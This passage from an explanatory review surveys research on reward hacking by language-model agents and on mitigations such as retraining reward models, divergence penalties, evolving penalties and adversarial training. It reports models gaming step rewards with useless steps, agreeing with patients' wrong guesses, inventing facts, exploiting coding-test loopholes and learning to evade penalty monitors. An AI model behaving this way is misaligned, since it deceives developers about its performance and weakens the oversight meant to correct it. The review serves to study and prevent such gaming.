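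The trained models were better at recovering from mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues inserted a wrong action and let both models continue, the trained model chose the better next action in 67.3 percent of cases in DeepCoder-MT and 65.7 percent in FrozenLake. It then completed 38.5 percent of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9 percent for the original model, and 51.3 percent of the FrozenLake games, compared with 38.6 percent. A restaurant agent could get better at booking by correcting the date after wrongly picking Saturday, even if it picks the wrong day as often as before.

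The pattern developed gradually during training. On DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331, while the average step score fell by 0.097. The researchers monitored the step score but did not train the agent on it, so the agent had no incentive to raise or lower it. A developer who relied on that score would have concluded that training was making the agent worse.

Gaming produces the opposite gap, in which the step score rises but success does not. A low correlation between step scores and success therefore doesn't show that an agent is gaming the scores. Part of the mismatch may also come from what the scores measure. FrozenLake's exact values assume perfect play after each move, but an agent that often makes mistakes may do better with a safer move that leaves room to recover. An estimate based on the agent's own later success, like Choudhury's, would account for this,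 but only for the version of the agent that produced the rollouts.

Zhu and colleagues also trained FrozenLake agents on the exact step values, and these agents performed better when they had few turns. Step rewards helped in this case, but developers can't calculate exact step values for an ordinary website. On BFCL, a set of tool-calling tasks without exact step values, methods that assign credit more finely than GRPO performed similarly to GRPO when turns were limited.

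### How to measure prevalence

Researchers could estimate all three quantities with one set of experiments. They would train the same web agent several times with a learned step reward and several times with outcome rewards alone, measuring true success throughout training. Both groups would need the same tasks and turn limit, since Zhu and colleagues found that the benefit of training could disappear when agents had few turns. A run would count as gamed if its step reward rose without a matching rise in success and its trajectories contained more useless, high-scoring steps than those from the outcome-only runs.

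People would then label a random sample of trajectories, including failed ones. The comparison runs matter here too because agents waste some steps even without step rewards. Suppose 30 percent of steps are useless after training on step rewards and 22 percent after training on outcomes alone. The step reward then accounts for about 8 percentage points, so counting all 30 percent as gaming would almost quadruple the estimate.

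The Accio Team's audit procedure can find possible cases of gaming in a large collection of trajectories. Programs first flag suspicious trajectories, including any with unusually high rewards for little work. A reviewer then assesses every trajectory in the context of its task, and a second reviewer independently checks any that look like cheating. For high-risk cases, the team compares the verdict with the record of tool calls and marks the case as unknown if the evidence is incomplete. This keeps false accusations low, but the true number of cases may be higher than the count. The procedure would also need a different standard of proof for step rewards, since one unnecessary page visit can't show that training caused the behavior.

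Replacing the human labels with a model's labels would make the results much less accurate. If Shang and colleagues' judge flagged 1,000 steps with the same accuracy it had on CUAStepBench, about 306 of those steps would be real errors, out of about 535 real errors in total. The raw count would be nearly twice the true number, and most of the flags would be wrong. Researchers could correct the total by having people label a sample, but the correction may become inaccurate after training, because an agent that games a judge produces more of the steps that similar judges mislabel.

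Repeated attempts at the same task also provide less information than their number suggests. An audit of 4,000 attempts at 50 tasks checks only 50 tasks for loopholes, so its uncertainty estimate should account for the number of tasks as well as the number of attempts.

The share of runs that end in gaming would take the most training to estimate, because each run provides only one observation. If ten independent runs show no gaming, the true rate could still be as high as 26 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Researchers would need 59 runs, all without gaming, to show that the rate is below 5 percent. Many of the experiments described so far ran each configuration only once.

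## Does updating or hardening the reward model stop the gaming?

Updating or hardening a reward model can delay gaming, but no tested method reliably stops it. A developer can retrain the reward model as the agent changes, keep the agent close to its earlier version, add penalties as new tricks appear, or train the reward model on examples built to fool it. Some of the evidence on retraining comes from agents that receive step rewards, but most of the evidence on the other methods comes from chat models and coding tasks.

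### Why a reward model goes out of date

A reward model is most accurate on behaviour that resembles its training sample. Suppose a developer trains a step reward model on 1,000 of the restaurant agent's steps. Only five open a restaurant's photo gallery, and four of those happen to come from attempts that ended in a reservation. The reward model may learn that opening a gallery is a good sign. As with the optional form fields described earlier, the mistake hardly matters until the agent trains on the scores and starts to open galleries often.

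Researchers call this change in behaviour "distribution shift", and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it as a key trigger of gaming. Developers can't prevent all of it without also preventing learning, because an agent that gets better at booking also reaches pages it rarely saw before, such as payment forms.

### Retraining the reward model alongside the agent

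WebRL, a 2024 system for training web agents, generated new tasks from the agent's failures. A learned model scored each attempt as a whole, so WebRL provides little evidence about step rewards. *OpenWebRL* (2026) also scores whole attempts. To replace GPT-4.1 as the judge, it trained a smaller model on 12,500 online attempts that GPT-4.1 had labelled. This gives the smaller model examples of the kind of behaviour it will score, but it also learns GPT-4.1's mistakes.

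Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, go further and retrain a step reward model at every training update. Their method, iStar, repeats this cycle:

1. The agent attempts each task eight times, and a program or judge decides which attempts succeeded.
2. A second language model, which usually starts as a copy of the agent, scores every step.
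3. The second model trains on pairs of one successful and one failed attempt. It learns to give the actions in the successful attempt a higher probability, relative to the agent's previous version, than those in the failed one.
4. The agent trains on the step scores and the outcomes together.

The reward for action $a_t$ compares the two models' probabilities:

$$r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid o_{1:t},x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid o_{1:t},x)}$$

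$\pi_\phi$ is the second model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the agent's previous version, $x$ is the task, $o_{1:t}$ is what the agent has observed so far, and $\beta$ sets the scale. Liu and colleagues set $\beta=0.05$, so if the second model assigns pressing the reserve button twice the probability that the old agent did, the step earns 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. If it assigns half the probability, the step earns about -0.035. They call these rewards implicit because nobody has to label single steps. But the action includes the agent's written reasoning, so a phrase that is common in successful attempts can earn reward as well as a useful click.

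On WebShop, the simulated online shop, a 7B Qwen2.5 agent succeeded on 21.5 percent of tasks before training. Training on outcomes alone with RLOO, a relative of GRPO, raised this to 77.4 percent, and adding iStar raised it to 86.5 percent, averaged over three runs. On a box-pushing puzzle, the success rate was 86.3 percent without iStar and 91.7 percent with it. Scores in simulated conversations also rose by 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale, or about 2 and 7 percent, though Liu and colleagues claim improvements of up to 14 and 48 percent.

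Liu and colleagues measured success and the length of attempts. A program checks the purchases in WebShop, so the agent did get better at shopping. Its attempts also became shorter, which is evidence against padding. But they did not measure gaming itself, for example by counting useless steps that earned high scores. The step rewards are also hard to compare over time because both models in the formula keep changing.

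The experiments don't isolate the effect of retraining either, because Liu and colleagues report no run in which the step reward model stopped updating. How training combines the rewards does matter. In single runs on WebShop, success was 76.6 percent with outcome rewards alone and 89.1 percent with iStar. When training added the step rewards to the outcome reward before calculating advantages, success was only 81.3 percent, so more than half of the gain disappeared even though the reward model was still updating.

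iStar also depends on correct outcome labels. If a judge on a live website accepts "reservation confirmed" from an agent that never pressed the button, the second model will learn to prefer that claim, and every update will reinforce the mistake.

*Online Process Reward Leanning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced the method as OPRL and claimed that its step rewards are a form of potential-based shaping and so leave the best policy unchanged. However, the derivation drops a term that is zero only if the agent's previous version is identical to a fixed reference model, which stops being true once the agent learns. The 2026 version omits the claim.

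*G-CAST* (2026) offers a more direct comparison between fixed and updated rewards, using e-commerce agents whose tasks changed over three periods. One agent kept its original reward, another got a single update, and a third got repeated updates that had to pass automatic checks before training used them. These are the average rewards:

| Reward | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
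| Fixed | 0.925 | 0.838 | 0.880 |
| Updated once | 0.938 | 0.849 | 0.881 |
| Updated repeatedly, with checks | 0.934 | 0.899 | 0.954 |

The single update had lost almost all its advantage by the third period. But the third agent's reward differed in both its checks and its number of updates, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Also, the table shows reward, not independently measured success.

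Retraining can fail if the new data contain the reward model's own mistakes. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) therefore filters the reward model's ratings for consistency with the outcome before retraining on them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that the agent and the reward model may still converge on a form of gaming that is harder to see. Choudhury's rounds of retraining greatly raised success without clearly ending the gaming.

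### Keeping the agent close to its earlier self

A divergence penalty lowers the agent's reward as its behaviour moves away from that of a reference model, usually the agent before reinforcement learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the standard form, in which training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward for response $y$ to task $x$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the agent $\pi$ differs from the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\kappa$ is the weight of the penalty. Training estimates the divergence from the ratio of the two models' probabilities for what the agent wrote.

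The penalty applies equally to good and bad changes. Suppose the reference model presses the reserve button 5 percent of the time when the form is complete, and training raises this to 50 percent. The probability is ten times as high, so with $\kappa=0.1$ the penalty for each press is 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23. The penalty for opening a photo gallery would be the same if its probability had risen by the same factor.

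A small penalty also still allows a lot of gaming. For a single choice between two actions, the best policy under the penalty multiplies their original odds by $e^{\Delta r/\kappa}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in their rewards. If the gallery wrongly scores 0.2 higher than a useful action, its odds rise by a factor of 7.4 with $\kappa=0.1$, but only 1.2 with $\kappa=1$. The heavier penalty would equally limit the shift toward an action that deserved to score 0.2 higher.

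The main result for agents comes from iStar. When Liu and colleagues added a divergence penalty, success on WebShop fell from 89.1 to 82.8 percent. They think the agent needs to move far from its original behaviour to do the task well. They compared one pair of runs and didn't measure whether the penalty reduced gaming.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found a similar drawback on a task where an automatic checker accepted both correct answers and answers that gamed it. A divergence penalty with a weight of 0.3 lowered accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent. Training was making gamed answers less common among those the checker accepted, and the penalty cancelled that improvement. A divergence penalty therefore helps only if the original model has a better mix of honest and gamed answers than training would produce.

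In chat, the penalty may not reduce gaming. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama models against a judge with penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. According to a stronger judge not used in training, all of these models gamed the training judge about as much as a model trained without a penalty.

A developer can loosen the restriction by periodically replacing the reference with the current model. In summarization, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) got better results from such resets than from a fixed penalty or a penalty that weakened on a schedule. The resets let the model move further from its starting point while staying close to behaviour that the reward model had scored reliably. But if an agent has already begun to open useless galleries, a reset makes that habit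 part of the new reference.

Stopping training early avoids the later damage but gives up later learning. In Choudhury's text game, stopping at the peak would have kept success at 82 percent instead of 70, but finding the peak would have required measuring success. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that true performance can start to fall before the reward stops rising, so waiting for the reward to level off may be too late. Checking real bookings also takes effort, and 100 checked attempts at each of two points in training would barely be enough to detect a fall from 82 to 70 percent, which is only about twice the standard error.

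A gaming detector could reduce this work. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used one to decide when to stop training a Llama 2 chat model, and GPT-4 rated the resulting answers better than those from training with a divergence penalty. The experiment did not involve an agent, and choosing the right stopping point requires a reliable detector.

### Adding penalties as tricks appear

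Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, leave the reward model unchanged and penalize its mistakes as the trained model exploits them. Every five training updates, a large language model reads 32 recent responses and learns which ones training is about to reinforce. It looks for undesirable behaviour that the reward model seems to favour, and may write one new penalty if it finds the behaviour in responses to at least two different prompts. A smaller model then checks every response against the active penalties. The reward becomes

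$$r_t(x,y)=r_{\text{RM}}(x,y)-\lambda\sum_j h_j(x,y)$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows behaviour $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The system drops a penalty once the sampled responses no longer trigger it.

Baldo and colleagues tested this on a chat model that writes replies to counselling patients and on one that writes short stories. They used separate benchmarks to estimate quality:

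| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, end | Stories, best | Stories, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

With the reward model alone, scores kept rising while quality fell. By the end, about 60 percent of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The penalties improved responses and made the decline in quality smaller, but they didn't eliminate the gaming. The penalized counselling model still averaged between one and two of the listed behaviours per reply, compared with more than four without penalties.

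The multi-turn test is closer to an agent's loop. The counselling model wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward was the average of the reward model's scores for them. Quality again rose and then fell with the reward model alone, but remained high with evolving penalties. The counselling model learned some of the same tricks as before, so the reward model still gave those tricks high scores even when it could see the earlier replies.

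A developer would need to change this set-up before using it for step rewards. It penalized a conversation once for each distinct behaviour, however many replies showed it, so a restaurant agent that reopened one page thirty times would get the same penalty as one that reopened it once. Training also gave every reply in a conversation the same advantage. A web version would have to penalize each useless step separately, and its judge would have to distinguish useless returns to the results page from necessary ones.

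The method can counter a trick only after it has appeared often enough for the language model to detect it, and checking every response adds computation to training. But penalties can work well when detection is good. In the coding tasks of *Countdown-Code* (2026), penalizing detected gaming let true performance recover and keep improving. Larger penalties also reduced gaming on programming tests outside the training tasks, from 38 to 15 percent on one and from 14 to 3 percent on another.

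### Training on examples built to fool the reward model

A developer can also look for the reward model's mistakes before the agent does. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a separate language model to write chat responses that the target reward model likes and another reward model dislikes. The attacking model's own reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}}=\begin{cases}R_1-\lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1>T\\ R_1-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

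where $R_1$ is the target's score, $R_2$ is the other reward model's score, and $T$ is the target's average score for ordinary responses to the same prompt. The constant $C$ makes any response below that average earn less than a successful attack. Bukharin and colleagues keep the responses on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly, and pair each with an ordinary response that they label as better. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack it again.

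The attacks succeeded more than 80 percent of the time against three leading reward models. After two rounds of adversarial training, the procedure no longer found successful attacks, and a chat model could train for three times as many steps before gaming appeared.

The attack relies on disagreement, so it can't find a mistake that both reward models make. This happened in Choudhury's ensemble, where all the reward models gave higher scores while the agent got worse. Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement barely correlated with quality on ordinary responses (-0.05) but correlated strongly with it on the attacking model's responses (-0.70). Disagreement therefore helps to find bizarre responses but helps little with plausible ones, which would probably include a restaurant agent opening one gallery too many.

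Labelling would also be riskier for web agents. An unusual route through a website may confuse one reward model and still end in a reservation, so a developer would have to check for the reservation before training the reward model to penalize the route. Each attack would require a full attempt on a website, which is much slower than writing a chat response.

Baldo and colleagues tried something similar, retraining their counselling reward model on the tricks they had already discovered by adding about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on a test set (78.6 percent versus 78.5), but the chat model gamed it too, mostly with new tricks. Bukharin and colleagues searched for weaknesses repeatedly instead of retraining once, which may explain their better result, though they only delayed the gaming.

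### What makes a penalty hold

Penalizing gaming requires a monitor to detect it, and an agent can learn to evade the monitor just as it learns to exploit a reward model. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied this with a 4B Qwen model and coding problems that contained a loophole. One monitor was a language model that read the answers, and the other was a classifier that read the Qwen model's internal activity. Most training runs ended in gaming despite the penalties.

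Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Simulated monitors with 70 and 90 percent accuracy matched or beat real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training, both in preventing gaming and in how well the model could program afterwards.

Suppose the restaurant agent takes ten equally common kinds of useless step and loses 1 point for each step a monitor flags. If the monitor randomly misses 10 percent of them, every kind carries an average penalty of 0.9 points, so the agent gains nothing by switching between kinds. A monitor that always detects nine kinds but never the tenth, say opening photo galleries, also catches 90 percent of useless steps before training. But opening galleries carries no penalty, so the agent can learn to do that instead, until the monitor catches almost none of its useless steps. The fixed list of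 empty commands in *Lean4AgenticRL* has the same weakness.

But a weak monitor isn't good enough just because its errors are random. In the coding task, a gamed answer earned 3.5 and a flag subtracted 3. With 90 percent accuracy, gaming earned 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25, because the model solved around 35 percent of the problems and the monitor wrongly flagged some honest answers. With 70 percent accuracy, gaming would earn 1.4 and honesty 0.65. Honesty earns more only when accuracy is above about 83 percent. The result for the 70 percent monitor is therefore stronger evidence of how badly the real monitors held up than of how little accuracy a developer needs.

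Testing a monitor before training doesn't show how much accuracy it will lose during training. Four language models were similarly accurate as monitors beforehand, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. Checking the results with a different judge may not solve the problem either. In three runs where the monitor's accuracy fell by 43 percent, the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34 percent on the same answers.

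Small or infrequent penalties for flagged answers failed to prevent gaming, while large ones increased the model's incentive to learn to avoid the monitor. In the strongest set-up, 40 percent of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers. Dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them taught the model less about the classifier, but it didn't prevent gaming completely and made no difference with the language-model monitor.

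Easier tasks reduced gaming even without a monitor. When the model could solve 20 percent of the training problems at the start, all the unmonitored runs ended in gaming. When it could solve 49 percent, 60 percent of the runs did, and gaming appeared about 70 updates later on average. Wong and colleagues combined easier tasks with more sensitive monitors and other changes in two text tasks. In medical chat, where the model gamed the reward by agreeing with patients' wrong guesses, the combination reduced gaming to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In biography writing, where the model invented facts, the language-model monitor reduced gaming by 86 percentage points, but the classifier by only 9.

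These experiments used one small model that wrote single answers without reasoning first, so they don't show how a web agent would respond to a monitor over thirty steps. But making the early tasks easier doesn't require a monitor. For example, a developer could start the restaurant agent on restaurants with plenty of free tables, so that it earns reward for honest bookings before it discovers a trick.
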